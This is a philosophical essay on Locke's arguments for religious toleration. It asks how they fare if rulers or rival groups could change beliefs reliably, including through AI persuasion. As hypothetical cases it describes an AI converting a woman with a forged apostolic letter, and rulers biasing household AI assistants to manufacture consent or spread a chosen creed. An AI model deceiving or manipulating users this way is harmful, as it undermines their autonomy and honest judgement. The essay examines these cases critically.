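Philosophers who study autonomy, or living by one's own values, have tried to distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Beth has thought carefully about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann but cannot persuade her, so he hires psychologists to find out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to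 copy them into Beth and erase any competing values. Neither woman knows about this. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls such pairs psychological twins. Most people feel that Ann governs herself and that Beth, at least in this part of her life, does not. Since the two now have the same values and abilities, the difference seems to lie in how they got them. Historical accounts hold that autonomy depends partly on this past, while internalist accounts hold that it depends only on the present structure of a person's mind. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), many philosophers take cases like Beth's to show that moral responsibility also depends partly on a person's past.

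The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people act freely and responsibly when they identify with the desires that move them, however they came to have those desires. He was writing about free action and responsibility, but Weimer takes him to imply that there is no difference between the twins to explain. McKenna argues that non-historical views of responsibility are still tenable, and counts Gerald Dworkin and Susan Wolf among those who have held them.

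Frankfurt's view is less strange than it may seem. Ann did not choose the parents and teachers who made her industrious, so she is no more the original author of her values than Beth is. Beth would also refuse an offer to restore her old values, and restoring them against her will would look like a second assault.

Some philosophers who disagree with Frankfurt still look for a difference between the twins as they are now. David Shoemaker suggests that victims of mind control cannot reflect critically on their new values and change them. Weimer replies that a manipulator could leave Beth's ability to reflect intact and make the new values so central that she judges the rest of her life by them and rarely questions them.

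John Christman argues that a person does not hold a value autonomously if she would feel alienated from it when she reflected on it knowing how she had acquired it. Weimer objects that her reaction depends on her present mind, which the manipulator has already altered. Likewise, a convert's gratitude is poor evidence that a ruler has done her no wrong, because a thorough enough procedure would make her grateful.

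Mele's test is roughly that someone is compelled to have a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and left her practically unable to get rid of it. This is probably the best reply to the objection about upbringing. A small child has few such capacities to bypass, and many people can give up the religion they grew up with. Beth had used her capacities for years, and the dean overrode the result. The test would still count some upbringings as compulsion, including the kind in Locke's *Essay* that fixes doctrines in children's minds for life. That seems right, since such an upbringing does to a child much of what the dean did to Beth.

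But Mele's test is about autonomy, and a value can be genuine without being autonomous. Beth really does love philosophy now. The historical view explains why the dean wronged her and why her new values may not be her own, but it does not show that they are fake. A defender of Locke's argument who relied on this view would have to add that God accepts only faith that is the believer's own in Mele's sense.

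Many of the dissenters whom Locke defended were Calvinists, who believed that God gives faith to people who have done nothing to earn it and cannot resist it. They would have had trouble accepting that a faith is spurious because it bypasses a person's judgement, since they thought God produces genuine faith that way. A Calvinist could answer that God may do to a person's mind what a king may not. That is a good objection to the king's authority, but it would hold even if the faith he produced were genuine.

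### Three converts

Suppose three Baptists, Martha, Ruth and Hannah, come to believe that infants should be baptised. An AI persuaded Martha with accurate arguments about the Bible and the early church. It persuaded Ruth with a letter it had forged in the name of one of the apostles' pupils. Officials altered Hannah's brain while she slept, and she woke up with the belief.

| Test of genuineness | Martha (accurate arguments) | Ruth (forged evidence) | Hannah (direct modification) |
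|---|---|---|---|
| Does the belief guide what she thinks and does? | Yes | Yes | Only if the procedure was thorough |
| Did she inquire sincerely? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does she hold it for good reasons? | Yes, unless the AI left out too much | No, though she thinks she does | Not at first |
| Does it pass Mele's historical test? | Yes | Probably | No, if she cannot shed it |
| Would present structure satisfy Frankfurt? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she identifies with it |

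The reply that a belief produced by manipulation isn't genuine is weak in Martha's case. She asked, considered and was convinced, which is how Locke thought people ought to change their minds. The AI may have chosen its arguments for their effect on her, but good preachers do that too. Anyone who called her belief a copy would have to say the same of the beliefs of most people converted by sermons.

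Her belief could still become less her own later. Weimer argues that autonomy requires continuing control over whether one keeps an attitude, as well as control over how one acquired it. He discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict for research and then finds she cannot get rid of the desire. Martha might lose control in another way if the AI answered her questions for years and kept every good objection to infant baptism from her. Her conversion would have been honest, but she would no longer be in a position to reconsider it.

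Ruth's case is open to dispute. Her reasons are bad, but she does not know this, and false evidence can produce real beliefs. Medieval Catholics sincerely but wrongly believed that the emperor Constantine had given the popes authority over the western Roman Empire, because somebody had forged a decree saying so. Ruth also used her judgement to assess the forged letter, so the forgery did not bypass it. On the other hand, the AI gave her something that only appeared to be a reason, and on Vernon's view that matters even if infant baptism is right.

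Telling her about the forgery would be one way to find out what her faith rests on. If she then dropped the belief, it had depended on the letter. But if she kept it because of other arguments she had met since, it would be hard to deny that the belief was now her own. A ruler has reason to worry about this test, since prompt corrections worked well against false evidence in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues.

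If God held the forgery against Ruth, he would be punishing her for the ruler's lie. Locke's complaint about forced worship gives no reason to expect this, because Ruth is not a hypocrite.

The reply is strongest in Hannah's case. She did not inquire, she had no reasons when the belief began, and the officials overrode a view she had formed for herself. Proast's defence does not cover her, because he was defending people who had considered the arguments. Comparing her with a child does not help the officials much, since a child has no settled religion for her parents to erase. Frankfurt's view is the main obstacle to the reply. If the procedure was thorough and Hannah wholeheartedly identifies with her new belief, he would see nothing missing in her, though he could still condemn what the officials did.

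Her case would be harder to judge if she had asked for the procedure because she wanted to believe and could not, as one of Pascal's readers might. Vernon discusses people who sensibly give up some freedom in advance. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, and some addicts commit themselves to treatment. These people know beforehand what they want and can tell afterwards whether they got it. Someone who lets the state change her religion agrees to judge the result by standards that the change will alter. That is a good reason to refuse, but if she consented anyway, the officials would not have overridden her judgement the way the dean overrode Beth's.

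### Rulers who would settle for less

Even at its strongest, the genuineness reply works only on people who care how a belief came about. A pious ruler who does care, and who agrees that God will reject Hannah's faith, could still think the procedure worthwhile because Hannah will now bring up her children in his church. Nobody will alter the children's brains, so their faith will be as genuine as that of anyone else raised in a religion.

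Other rulers have no interest in the matter. Some want only outward conformity. Orwell's Party is more troubling because it wants Winston to believe. It tortures him until he loves its leader, and it does not mind that torture is the cause. A modern party or movement could also want sincere believers without caring what made them believe. Sincere believers vote, give money, inform on their neighbours and fight without being watched, and they do so just as well if a machine produced their loyalty.

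Such a ruler would care about the origin of a belief only if it affected how long the belief lasted. He might avoid the forgery that converted Ruth, since she could discover it and change her mind. If direct modification worked, he would probably prefer it, because his technicians could design Hannah's belief to survive her learning where it came from.

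## If minds could be changed reliably, which of Locke's other arguments would remain?

Suppose a ruler had a method that made people sincerely believe whatever religion he chose, painlessly and almost every time. No such method exists, but if one did, Locke's argument from belief would fail completely. Locke would then have to rely on his argument from mandate, that nobody has given rulers authority over belief, and his argument from error, that most rulers would impose a false creed.

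### A power that nobody would grant

Locke thought that neither God nor the people had given rulers this authority. A better method of conversion would not change the point about God, just as a surgeon's skill does not entitle her to operate on people without their consent. Proast would have replied that somebody must have a right to use any force that is useful and necessary for saving souls. A reliable method would be useful to a ruler with the true religion, but it might not be necessary.

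If minds could be changed reliably, Locke's claim that nobody can believe on command would no longer be true, since a subject who wanted to share the king's faith could ask to have his mind changed. Locke's claim that nobody can let someone else choose his religion would remain. "Can" here seems to mean something like "can reasonably", so the question is whether it would be reasonable for the people to give the king this power.

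The historian David Wootton argues that it would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that force may occasionally change a person's beliefs, but too rarely for people to have good reason to let a government use it. Someone who expects to keep his faith under persecution has every reason to prevent the persecution. John Bunyan, who spent twelve years in Bedford gaol because he would not promise to stop preaching, could have reasoned this way in advance. But the argument weakens as the method improves, because if the procedure were painless and nearly always worked, Bunyan could expect to become a contented Anglican.

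Wootton has another argument, which does not depend on how well force works. Governments seek power rather than truth, so they are poor guides to religion. Rulers also hold many different religions, and if only one is true, any particular ruler is probably wrong. Suppose a woman thinks her own religion has a 50% chance of being true and her ruler's has a 20% chance. If she agrees to a method of conversion that works 10% of the time, her chance of ending up with the true religion falls to 47%. If the method always works, her chance falls to 20%, so she has a stronger reason to refuse. But the main premise of this version of the argument from mandate comes from the argument from error.

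It is also less persuasive to people who share their ruler's religion. An Anglican in 1670 might have welcomed a method that kept her children in the Church of England. But if Parliament had created one for Charles II, his Catholic brother James would have inherited it in 1685.

Stanton finds a further reason for limiting consent in Locke's *Two Treatises*. People belong to God, who made them for his own purposes, so nobody has unlimited power over himself, and nobody can give a ruler more power than he has. Locke was writing about power over life and property. Extending the argument to belief takes another step, but not a large one, since people need their judgement to carry out God's purposes. The argument would survive even a perfect method of conversion, but only for readers who accept the theology.

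Eric Mack, in an introductory essay on the *Letter*, points to a more worldly argument. Locke notes that nobody punishes a neighbour for sowing his land badly, marrying off his daughter foolishly or drinking away his money. People accept that these are the neighbour's own mistakes to make, and Locke thinks a man's soul is at least as much his own business as his fields are. A ruler may not interfere without the man's agreement, even if the man would benefit. "God himself will not save men against their wills," Locke adds. This premise does not depend on whether the interference works, so a more effective method does not weaken it, though readers who approve of compulsory seat belts may not accept it.

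### Consent that the ruler has manufactured

All these arguments about consent face a problem Locke had no reason to consider, which is that a ruler who can change any belief can change beliefs about his own authority. He could make his subjects believe that he ought to have charge of their souls and then hold a vote. Almost all of them would sincerely agree, and nobody would be saved against his will.

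Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that nobody can believe at will, later proposed a principle that deals with such a vote. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005) distinguishes governing people from merely overpowering them. The ancient Spartans enslaved a people called the Helots and openly treated them as enemies. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when they took office. Most states go further and claim that their subjects would be wrong to resist. Williams thinks a state that claims this owes each subject a justification, and that its power to coerce them cannot be that justification.

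A state could get round this requirement by drilling its subjects into accepting whatever justification it offered. Williams therefore adds what he calls the critical theory principle: acceptance does not count if it was produced by the coercive power it is supposed to justify. The ruler's vote therefore does not count, since it shows only that his method works.

The ruler might object that he did not coerce anyone. But as Aytac (2021) interprets the principle in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, manufactured acceptance is a circular justification, because the power that needs justifying produced the acceptance. A job applicant who writes his own reference has the same problem, whether or not he bullied anyone into signing it. So although Williams's wording mentions coercive power, the reason behind it also applies to a ruler who wins consent by biasing everyone's household assistant.

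Deciding when power has "produced" acceptance is harder, as Williams admits. Every government teaches children to respect its laws, and if any such influence invalidated consent, hardly any state would ever have been legitimate. Aytac objects that the principle already excludes too much, because people sometimes accept a government when they identify with the power it exercises over others. A loyal Anglican might have supported the Restoration monarchy partly because it suppressed dissenters. The monarchy's power would then have produced her support without dominating her. Aytac proposes narrowing the principle so that it excludes only acceptance that comes from dominating the people who accept.

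On the narrower principle, consent would still be worthless if officials had altered people's brains to get it. It is less clear whether consent would count if an honest AI advocate had persuaded people to trust the government with their religion. One reasonable test is whether, before they agreed, they could hear the case against the arrangement from somebody the ruler did not control. This fits Williams's remark that liberals value free speech in the first instance because citizens need to know whether the state's power is justified.

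Williams's principle invalidates the ruler's mandate from the people, but it does not refute a ruler's claim that God appointed him and that he never needed their consent. Locke had often met that claim. His reply, which does not depend on whether rulers can change their subjects' minds, was that being king does not make anyone wiser about religion. In the *Two Treatises* he writes that absolute monarchs "are but Men". Stanton adds that Locke thought God's grace deepens a person's faith without increasing his knowledge, so even a ruler who had received it could not claim to know better than his subjects.

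Williams also doubts that toleration can rest on the value of autonomy, because the ideal is contested and its supporters would find it difficult to say which kinds of social pressure it forbids. He prefers to start from a limit on the state. On that view, a man may think his neighbour's life sinful, argue with him and warn his children to keep away from him, while holding that nobody should use the power of the state to change him. This limit would apply even to a state with the technology to convert the neighbour, but it would not protect him from a church or company with the same technology.

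### "Only the true religion"

Locke designed his argument from error for a ruler whose penalties did change minds, so a reliable way of changing them does not refute it. The political theorist Alex Tuckness builds an interpretation of Locke around this argument in *Locke and the Legislative Point of View*. He argues that people should act politically only on principles that a reasonable legislator would endorse, and that such a legislator would avoid rules that are self-defeating when fallible people apply them.

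According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tuckness thinks Locke moved towards this idea in his later letters and away from asking what individuals would consent to. Locke had God in mind as the legislator. Suppose God commanded every magistrate to use force to promote the true religion. The king of France would promote Catholicism, the king of Sweden Lutheranism and the sultan Islam, each sincerely obeying the same command. At most one of them would be promoting the true religion. God would have foreseen this, so he would not have given the command.

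Proast replied that the command is to promote the religion that *is* true, so most of these rulers, who promote false ones, disobey it, however sincere they are. He added that anyone who is not a complete sceptic must think the reasons for his own religion are better than those for the others.

Locke answered that "every church is orthodox to itself", so any magistrate allowed to enforce only the true religion will enforce his own. Vernon points out that Locke also thought a political theory should work in more than one country, so Proast could not assume an English king with an English church.

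Proast has a point, though, because people often misapply good rules. The police sometimes arrest innocent people, and hardly anyone concludes that they should never arrest anybody. But the police are right often enough for the rule allowing arrests to be worth having, and courts can release people who were wrongly arrested. The rule would be much harder to defend if nine arrests in ten were mistakes and prisoners came to believe in their own guilt. So Tuckness's test has to be whether fallible rulers would do more harm than good with the power to convert, not whether they would ever misuse it.

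A ruler who is certain of his religion may agree that the rule would be disastrous if every king followed it, and still think it would do good in his own kingdom. On Tuckness's reading, Locke could reply that God makes laws for all magistrates and has made no exception for this one. That should worry a pious ruler, but an atheist who wanted everyone to share his political creed would need a different reason to hold back. The argument is more useful to people drafting a constitution, because they do not know who will hold power in fifty years.

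Between 1547 and 1558 the English crown passed from Henry VIII to Edward VI, then Mary, then Elizabeth, and the official religion changed with each succession. Locke mocks the clergy for changing their articles of faith to suit whoever was on the throne. If these rulers had used a reliable method of conversion, the whole country would have sincerely converted three times, and a person's faith at death would have depended on the year she died.

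### How much harm would a better method do?

A simple model makes the argument from error more exact. Let *t* be the share of people who hold the true religion, and *q* the share who live under rulers who hold it. Every ruler tries to convert all his subjects and succeeds with a share *s* of them. Those people now have their ruler's religion, so *q* of them have the true one. The rest keep whatever religion they had, so *t* of them have the true one. The new share of people with the true religion is therefore

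(1 − *s*)*t* + *sq* = *t* + *s*(*q* − *t*).

Suppose 30% of people hold the true religion but only 20% live under rulers who do. The middle column below shows the results, and the last column shows the results with the two figures swapped.

| Success rate (*s*) | Share with the true religion if *t* = 30% and *q* = 20% | Share with the true religion if *t* = 20% and *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 21% |
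| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 21% | 29% |

A more reliable way of changing minds does more good if rulers are right more often than their subjects, and more harm if they are right less often. The success rate affects only the size of the good or harm. If rulers in the 1660s were right less often than their subjects, it was fortunate that their fines and prisons were bad at changing minds.

A weak method would eventually have almost the same effect as a reliable one if rulers kept using it. In the first case, ten rounds at a 10% success rate would bring the share down from 30% to about 23.5%, and twenty rounds to about 21%. This assumes that rulers keep their religions and that nobody who loses the truth finds it again.

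So the argument from error depends on whether *q* is smaller than *t*. Locke's estimate that fewer than one ruler in ten has the true religion is roughly an estimate of *q*, but not of *t*. Most people in 1689 had the religion of their country, which was usually that of its rulers, so the two figures may have been close. Locke's claim that rulers are only men, with the same faculties as everyone else, also suggests they would be right about as often as their subjects. If the figures are equal, conversion makes no overall difference.

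Locke's argument in the *Letter*, where he asks "what hopes is there that more men would be led into it", needs only *q* to equal *t*. In that case no more people are saved, and the ruler has interfered with everybody's mind without benefit. To show that conversion does positive harm, Locke needs rulers to be worse judges than their subjects. Wootton gives this some support by pointing out that rulers seek power. Mack finds another reason in the *Letter*, which is that truth does best when people can argue freely, so a magistrate who suppresses dissent is less likely to have it than a subject in a country that allows debate. On the other side, a king, unlike a ploughman, can consult the best theologians in the country, although he also appoints them.

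The model assumes that a true religion and a false one are equally easy to spread. Locke thought truth had an advantage, and a large enough advantage would change the result. With *t* at 30% and *q* at 20%, and true believers spread evenly across countries, 24% of all people hold the truth under a ruler who does not, and 14% hold a false belief under a ruler who has the truth. Conversion would do more good than harm only if the true religion were more than 1.7 times as easy to spread as a false one (24 divided by 14). In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, truth had that kind of advantage only when the AI was told to be accurate, and a ruler with a false creed would have reason not to give that instruction.

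### An AI that is right more often than people are

The hardest case for Locke is a persuader more reliable than the people it persuades. He could assume none existed, because every persuader was a human with the same faculties as everyone else. An AI might read everything written on both sides of a dispute and make fewer reasoning mistakes than any bishop.

Suppose every ruler used AI advocates that argued for whatever the AI judged to be true, and that 60% of people lived where the AI was right. If 30% of people believed the truth to begin with and the advocates persuaded 90% of everyone, 57% would believe it afterwards, so almost twice as many people would be saved. On those figures, the argument from error fails and instead supports conversion.

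The figure of 60% assumes that rulers would let the AI decide what to argue. A ruler is much more likely to choose the creed himself and use the AI to spread it, in which case *q* depends on how reliable he is, however clever the AI is. Tuckness's test applies here too. If a law allowed rulers to convert people whenever their AI was more reliable than their subjects, most rulers would judge its reliability by whether it agreed with them. A ruler could show that he was an exception by letting the AI convert him first, but probably few would.

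Even with an honest king, there is a risk that the average doesn't show. If different countries used different AI systems, some would be right about religion and others wrong. But suppose the whole world used the same system, with a 60% chance of being right. The share of people with the truth would rise from 30% to 93% if the system was right, and fall to 3% if it was wrong. The average is still 57%, but there would be a 40% chance of losing nearly everyone who could have pointed out the mistake.

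In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill defended free discussion on the grounds that people are fallible and find their errors by hearing from those who disagree. Goldie warns against confusing Mill with Locke, since Mill celebrated religious diversity and Locke only defended it, but this argument does not depend on liking diversity. Mill thought we are entitled to act on an opinion as true only if others have "complete liberty of contradicting and disproving" it. A government that silences its critics therefore loses its main reason for thinking it was right to do so.

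Reliably converting critics would be worse than silencing them, because no critics would remain. Mill did not share Locke's confidence that truth does well on its own. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities put it down each time. In his view, truth's only advantage is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when it can survive. A reliable method of conversion would remove even that advantage, because the AI could change the mind of anyone who rediscovered the truth.

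Mill's argument also raises the question of how anyone knows the AI is right 60% of the time. People could test it on questions whose answers they can check, such as the date of a manuscript or the meaning of a Greek verb. They cannot check whether God is three persons, so a good record on checkable questions is only weak evidence that the AI is right about the Trinity. As in Williams's circle about authority, people's confidence in the AI's reliability after the conversion would be no evidence for it, because the AI would have produced that confidence.

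Conversion by such an AI might still do more good than harm. Suppose that under toleration, free argument raises the share of people who believe the truth by one percentage point a year. Going from 30% to the 57% that conversion is expected to reach immediately would then take 27 years. Many people would die in error in the meantime, and a ruler who believed in hell could hardly ignore them. In religion the wait might be much longer, since centuries of argument have not brought Catholics and Protestants noticeably closer to agreement. Mill's argument works best for subjects such as medicine, where people do find their mistakes, and it may work worst for religion.

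A ruler with a very reliable AI could also use it more gently, by letting everyone consult it, publishing its record and allowing its critics to answer. People often defer to someone who clearly knows more, and Locke had no objection to that. People who trusted the AI would follow its advice, and the rest could still notice if it was wrong. This would convert fewer than 90% of people, but the ruler would need to explain why that was not enough, and in particular why people with good advice could not be trusted to find the truth themselves.

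### Was force ever necessary?

Stanton thinks Locke mainly cared about a question close to this one. He argues that most modern readers misplace the dispute by taking Locke to be saying that force is *insufficient* to produce true or sincere belief. Stanton agrees that Locke thought so, but says that nearly everyone else did too, including people who wanted the state to use force. The Puritan minister Richard Baxter wrote that magistrates "cannot force men to Believe" and, in the same sentence, that they "must force them to submit to holy Doctrine". Baxter already accepted that force cannot produce belief, so Locke could not have refuted him by pointing it out.

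Baxter and others thought force was *necessary*, because they believed fallen human beings could not turn to God without help. Many writers compared the ruler to a father and his subjects to children. Defenders of the Church of England also held that it was plainly the true church, so anyone who stayed outside it must need guidance because of some defect of mind or character.

On Stanton's reading, Locke rejected this picture entirely. He held that God is too wise to give people a purpose without the means to achieve it, so ordinary human faculties must be good enough to find out what God wants. Since everyone has the same faculties, nobody is naturally fit to direct everyone else. Locke put this point to Proast in the *Third Letter*. Proast had admitted that force could do nothing without preaching and grace, so Locke asked why it was "a more competent means than preaching; or why necessary?"

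If Stanton is right, a reliable method of persuasion weakens Locke's case very little. An AI that converted every dissenter in England would prove that AI persuasion was sufficient to convert them. A ruler who wanted to use it on Proast's principles would still have to show that the dissenters could not have found the truth without it.

Tate has attacked Stanton's interpretation along with several others, and Stanton (2017), in *Natural law, judgement, and toleration in Locke*, replied that Tate's claims have no basis in the texts. The *Letter* only partly supports Stanton's interpretation. One of its three main considerations is that force cannot produce belief, and the clearest passage Stanton quotes about necessity comes from the *Third Letter*, which Locke wrote after Proast had challenged the original argument. Necessity may have become Locke's main point only then. For anyone deciding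 whether to accept the argument from necessity today, its history matters less than whether it is a good argument.

An obvious objection is that people disagree about religion so much that most of them must be wrong, which casts doubt on whether their faculties are adequate. Proast said roughly this, and Locke's own low opinion of rulers' creeds seems to support him. Stanton's account contains a possible answer. Locke came to think that God requires very little doctrine. In *The Reasonableness of Christianity* (1695) he reduced the essential belief to the proposition that Jesus is the Messiah, and held that faith in this makes up for people's failure to obey God's law perfectly. On this view, a Baptist and an Anglican can disagree all their lives about infant baptism and bishops without endangering their salvation. A Muslim's or a Jew's salvation might still be in danger, so the answer does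 not cover everyone Locke wanted to tolerate.

A ruler could also say that he does not care whether his method is necessary. If half his subjects would reach the truth without help and nearly all would reach it with the AI, he will want to use the AI. Proast could not say this, because he derived the ruler's right from necessity as well as usefulness. But if a ruler thinks that saving more souls is reason enough, arguing that the AI is unnecessary does not stop him. Locke would then have to argue from the limits of the ruler's office. Stanton thinks Locke does argue this way. On Stanton's reading, natural law confines government to worldly purposes and makes any other use of its power unlawful, however much good it might do.

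Stanton concedes that few people today will accept the natural theology behind all this, and says that a modern Lockean needs a secular substitute. A modest one is that most adults can manage their own beliefs tolerably well if they have access to evidence and to people who disagree, even if they are less reliable than the best AI. Unlike Locke's claim about what God had given everyone, this one could become false. If people had relied on a ruler's AI assistant for so long that they could no longer assess an argument without it, the ruler could truthfully say that they needed his guidance, even though he had caused that need.

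## Would rivals of equal strength still have reason to tolerate each other?

The ruler in Locke's argument can try to convert his subjects without worrying that they will do the same to him. But suppose two groups of similar size and wealth each think the other's moral code is disastrously wrong, and neither governs the other. They might be Catholics and Protestants in a sixteenth-century German city, or two political movements today. Either can try to convert the other, and each has to expect the other to try.

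Equals can tolerate each other, as Williams argues in *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?*, because a tolerant attitude does not depend on being stronger. This differs from the usual view of toleration as something a strong group shows a weak one.

### A truce

The simplest arrangement between such groups is a truce, which philosophers call a modus vivendi (Latin for "way of living"). In *Justice as Fairness*, John Rawls (2001) compares it to a treaty between two states with opposed interests. They set terms that neither would gain by breaking, but both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change. His example is the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. If either side had become dominant, it would have stopped tolerating the other.

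Williams says that holding back because the balance of power is too delicate to disturb "is not toleration". In the strict sense, he thinks, a tolerant person believes that others have a right to their views. In an essay in Heyd's *Toleration* (1996), he used the word more loosely, counting a truce as a *practice* of toleration without a tolerant attitude behind it. He called such a truce a "Hobbesian equilibrium" and thought it notoriously unstable. Groups that know they are in one are tempted to strike first, especially if they expect that people who merely conform will have grandchildren who believe.

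The British philosopher John Gray, whom Alessandro Ferrara quotes, has a more favorable view of truces. He finds two philosophies in liberalism. One treats toleration as a way to reach agreement on the truth, and the other treats it as a search for terms of peace between people with different ways of life who may never agree. Gray prefers the second, and so thinks a truce that keeps the peace has already achieved the purpose of toleration.

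Locke's argument from belief gives rivals of equal strength a practical reason for a truce, since trying to convert each other by force is not worth the effort, but it gives them no principle of toleration. Leiter, in *Why Tolerate Religion?*, says that it only mimics principled toleration, because it rests on the state's lack of tools to cure heretics rather than on a moral reason to let them flourish.

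### When conversion pays

Suppose two groups each choose whether to attack, by running a campaign to convert the other, or to hold back. Attacking uses up 10 of the attacker's points. The campaign succeeds with probability *s*, in which case the attacker gains 100 points and the other group loses 100, judged by the values it had before.

| | *s* = 5% | *s* = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
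| Only one attacks | Attacker −5, other −5 | Attacker 70, other −80 |
| Both attack | −10 each | −10 each |

A campaign uses up 10 points. At a 5% chance of success, it brings in 5 on average, so each group does better by holding back, whatever the other does. At 80%, it brings in 80, so each does better by attacking, again whatever the other does. But if both attack, both end up at −10, when they could have had 0 by leaving each other alone. If both campaigns succeed, the groups swap creeds, like the Reynolds brothers in Locke's story, and each is still down 10 points.

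Game theorists call the 80% case a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic problems for testing AI models, includes an arms race with the same structure, in which a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous drones with a rival state. Both states would benefit if both kept to a limit, but the minister's worst outcome is to keep to it while the rival secretly builds more.

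Attacking changes a group's result by 100*s* − 10, so a group gains by attacking once the success rate *s* exceeds 10%. If AI cut the cost of a campaign from 10 to 1, the threshold would fall to 1%, and even the 5% method would be worth using. A technology could therefore end a truce by making persuasion cheaper without making it more effective, though the cost of getting people to listen would limit the saving.

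The switch also depends on the stakes. A group that believes it is saving its neighbours from hell might value success at 10,000 and the losses from a campaign at 10, which makes the campaign worth running at any success rate above 0.1%. Telling such a group that force rarely works is therefore unlikely to stop it. Locke's original claim, that force *cannot* produce belief, was so useful to him because no stakes are high enough to justify persecution if the success rate is zero. His later argument that persecution makes enemies works just as well if a campaign loses more people than it gains.

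When an attack has a 5% chance of success, nobody can tell from a group's behaviour whether it holds back on principle or because it expects to lose by attacking. Leiter thinks principled toleration matters only where a group could "effectively and reliably" change the other's beliefs and still sees a moral or epistemic reason not to. In the example, a group would show this kind of toleration by holding back at an 80% chance of success and giving up 70 points.

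### What could restore restraint

Rivals who expect to deal with each other for years may hold back to avoid retaliation. Suppose each group leaves the other alone until it is attacked, and from then on attacks every year. A group that breaks the truce at 80% gains 70 points in the first year and loses 10 in each later year. It gains nothing on average by breaking the truce if, each year, the contest has at least an 87.5% chance of continuing for another year.

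However, this assumes that the victims recover and can retaliate at full strength. If a successful conversion is permanent, there is only a one in five chance that anyone will be left to fight back. The threat of retaliation then reduces the value of attacking first from 70 points to about 68, however much the attacker cares about the future. So repeated dealings protect well against methods whose effects fade, but hardly at all against a method whose effects are permanent. In experiments, most of the effect of a single AI conversation has faded.

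Defences against persuasion would help if they were strong enough. A defence would have to block seven of every eight otherwise successful conversions to bring a method's success rate from 80% down to 10%, where attacking is no longer worthwhile. Halving the rate would still leave it 30 points above that threshold. A group might give its members an AI adviser that checks the other side's claims and answers its arguments. Stopping members from hearing those arguments would be easier, but the group's leaders would then be doing to their own people what Waldron's censor does to his. A defence compatible with toleration has to let people hear the arguments and still be able to reject them.

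The most obvious remedy is an agreement, but each side must be able to check that the other is keeping it. Inspectors can count drones, but a persuasion campaign is harder to check because it looks like ordinary conversation, and Shen and colleagues found that its wording is a poor guide to its effect. The groups would probably have to open their AI systems to inspection, including the instructions and training behind them. They would also need a penalty for cheating. Cheating is worth 70 points, so if the penalty is 100, inspectors have to catch at least 70% of cheats.

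An agreement not to convert each other would also be harder to enforce than an arms treaty. A country that discovers its neighbour has secretly built missiles still wants to complain, but a group that has been converted may be glad of it and ask for the penalty to be dropped. Somebody else would therefore have to enforce the agreement, and anyone strong enough to punish both groups would be close to ruling them.

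Danger can arise even before either side has a reliable method. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell to analyse a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. In Fearon's games, a defender tries to convince a challenger that it will fight, whereas here the state tries to convince its rival that it will not use its advantage to override the rival's sovereignty. The rival sees what the state does to reassure it, then decides whether to start a preventive conflict before the advantage arrives.

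The two groups could face the same problem. Suppose one will have the 80% method next year, and the other could destroy it now but would lose 20 points itself. If the second group waits and the first turns out to be aggressive, the second loses 80 points on average, so it does better to strike if it thinks the chance of aggression is above 25%. It could therefore attack a group that sincerely meant no harm, even if it was 70% sure of that group's good intentions.

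A promise would not help much, because an aggressive group would make the same promise. To be convincing, the stronger group has to do something an aggressive group would refuse to do, such as letting its rival's engineers disable the system. Locke refused to tolerate people who taught that promises to heretics do not bind. His refusal is easier to understand if peace between the faiths depends on promises.

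In the example, neither group wants its own values rewritten, but that wish does not affect whether it attacks, because its own campaign does nothing to stop the other side's. If a group lost 1,000 points instead of 100 when converted, attacking at 80% would still leave it 70 points better off than holding back. The fear of being converted gives both groups a strong reason to negotiate an agreement and pay for inspectors, but no reason to hold back without an agreement.

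The wish could restore restraint if it became a reason not to do the same to others. A group that hated the thought of having its own values rewritten might count the rival's loss as partly its own. At 80%, it would have to give that loss at least seven eighths of the weight it gives its own gain. Few rivals care that much about each other. A zealot who does care is no safer, because he thinks conversion benefits the other group, and he may sincerely say that he would want somebody to convert him if he were the one in error.

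### Does new technology favour the attacker?

Some writers on AI fear that technology will make it easier to impose an outcome than to protect people's boundaries. They point out that over the last few centuries, changes that increased welfare, such as women's rights, have mostly respected freedom too. But sufficiently powerful technology lets its owner pursue one idea of the good so far that it conflicts with everyone else's, and other people's rights then become obstacles. These writers want inventors to prioritise tools that protect boundaries. Their favourite example is encryption, because a message that takes almost no effort to scramble can be practically impossible for an outsider to read.

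In the example's terms, they predict that *s* will rise faster than defenders can bring it down. The evidence on persuasion doesn't yet support this. Capable AI systems out-argue people, but quick corrections by a second AI undid the damage, and hidden persuasion in everyday use had little effect. Defenders also have an advantage because members of a group see their friends and families far more often than they see the group's rivals.

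Encryption is an imperfect model for defending a mind, because it keeps every outsider out, whereas people need to let other people's arguments in, if only to find their own mistakes. A filter that shields a congregation from a hostile campaign could also help its elders keep the young from hearing that anyone disagrees. Whether protective tools favour toleration depends on whether the individual or the group controls them.

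Researchers could test the prediction by having an AI argue against people's views and giving a randomly chosen half of those people an equally capable adviser to consult during the conversation. If the adviser removed seven eighths of the AI's effect on people's views, defence would be keeping up with attack by the standard of the example. Researchers would need to repeat the test with each new generation of AI, since attackers and defenders will both improve.

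### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

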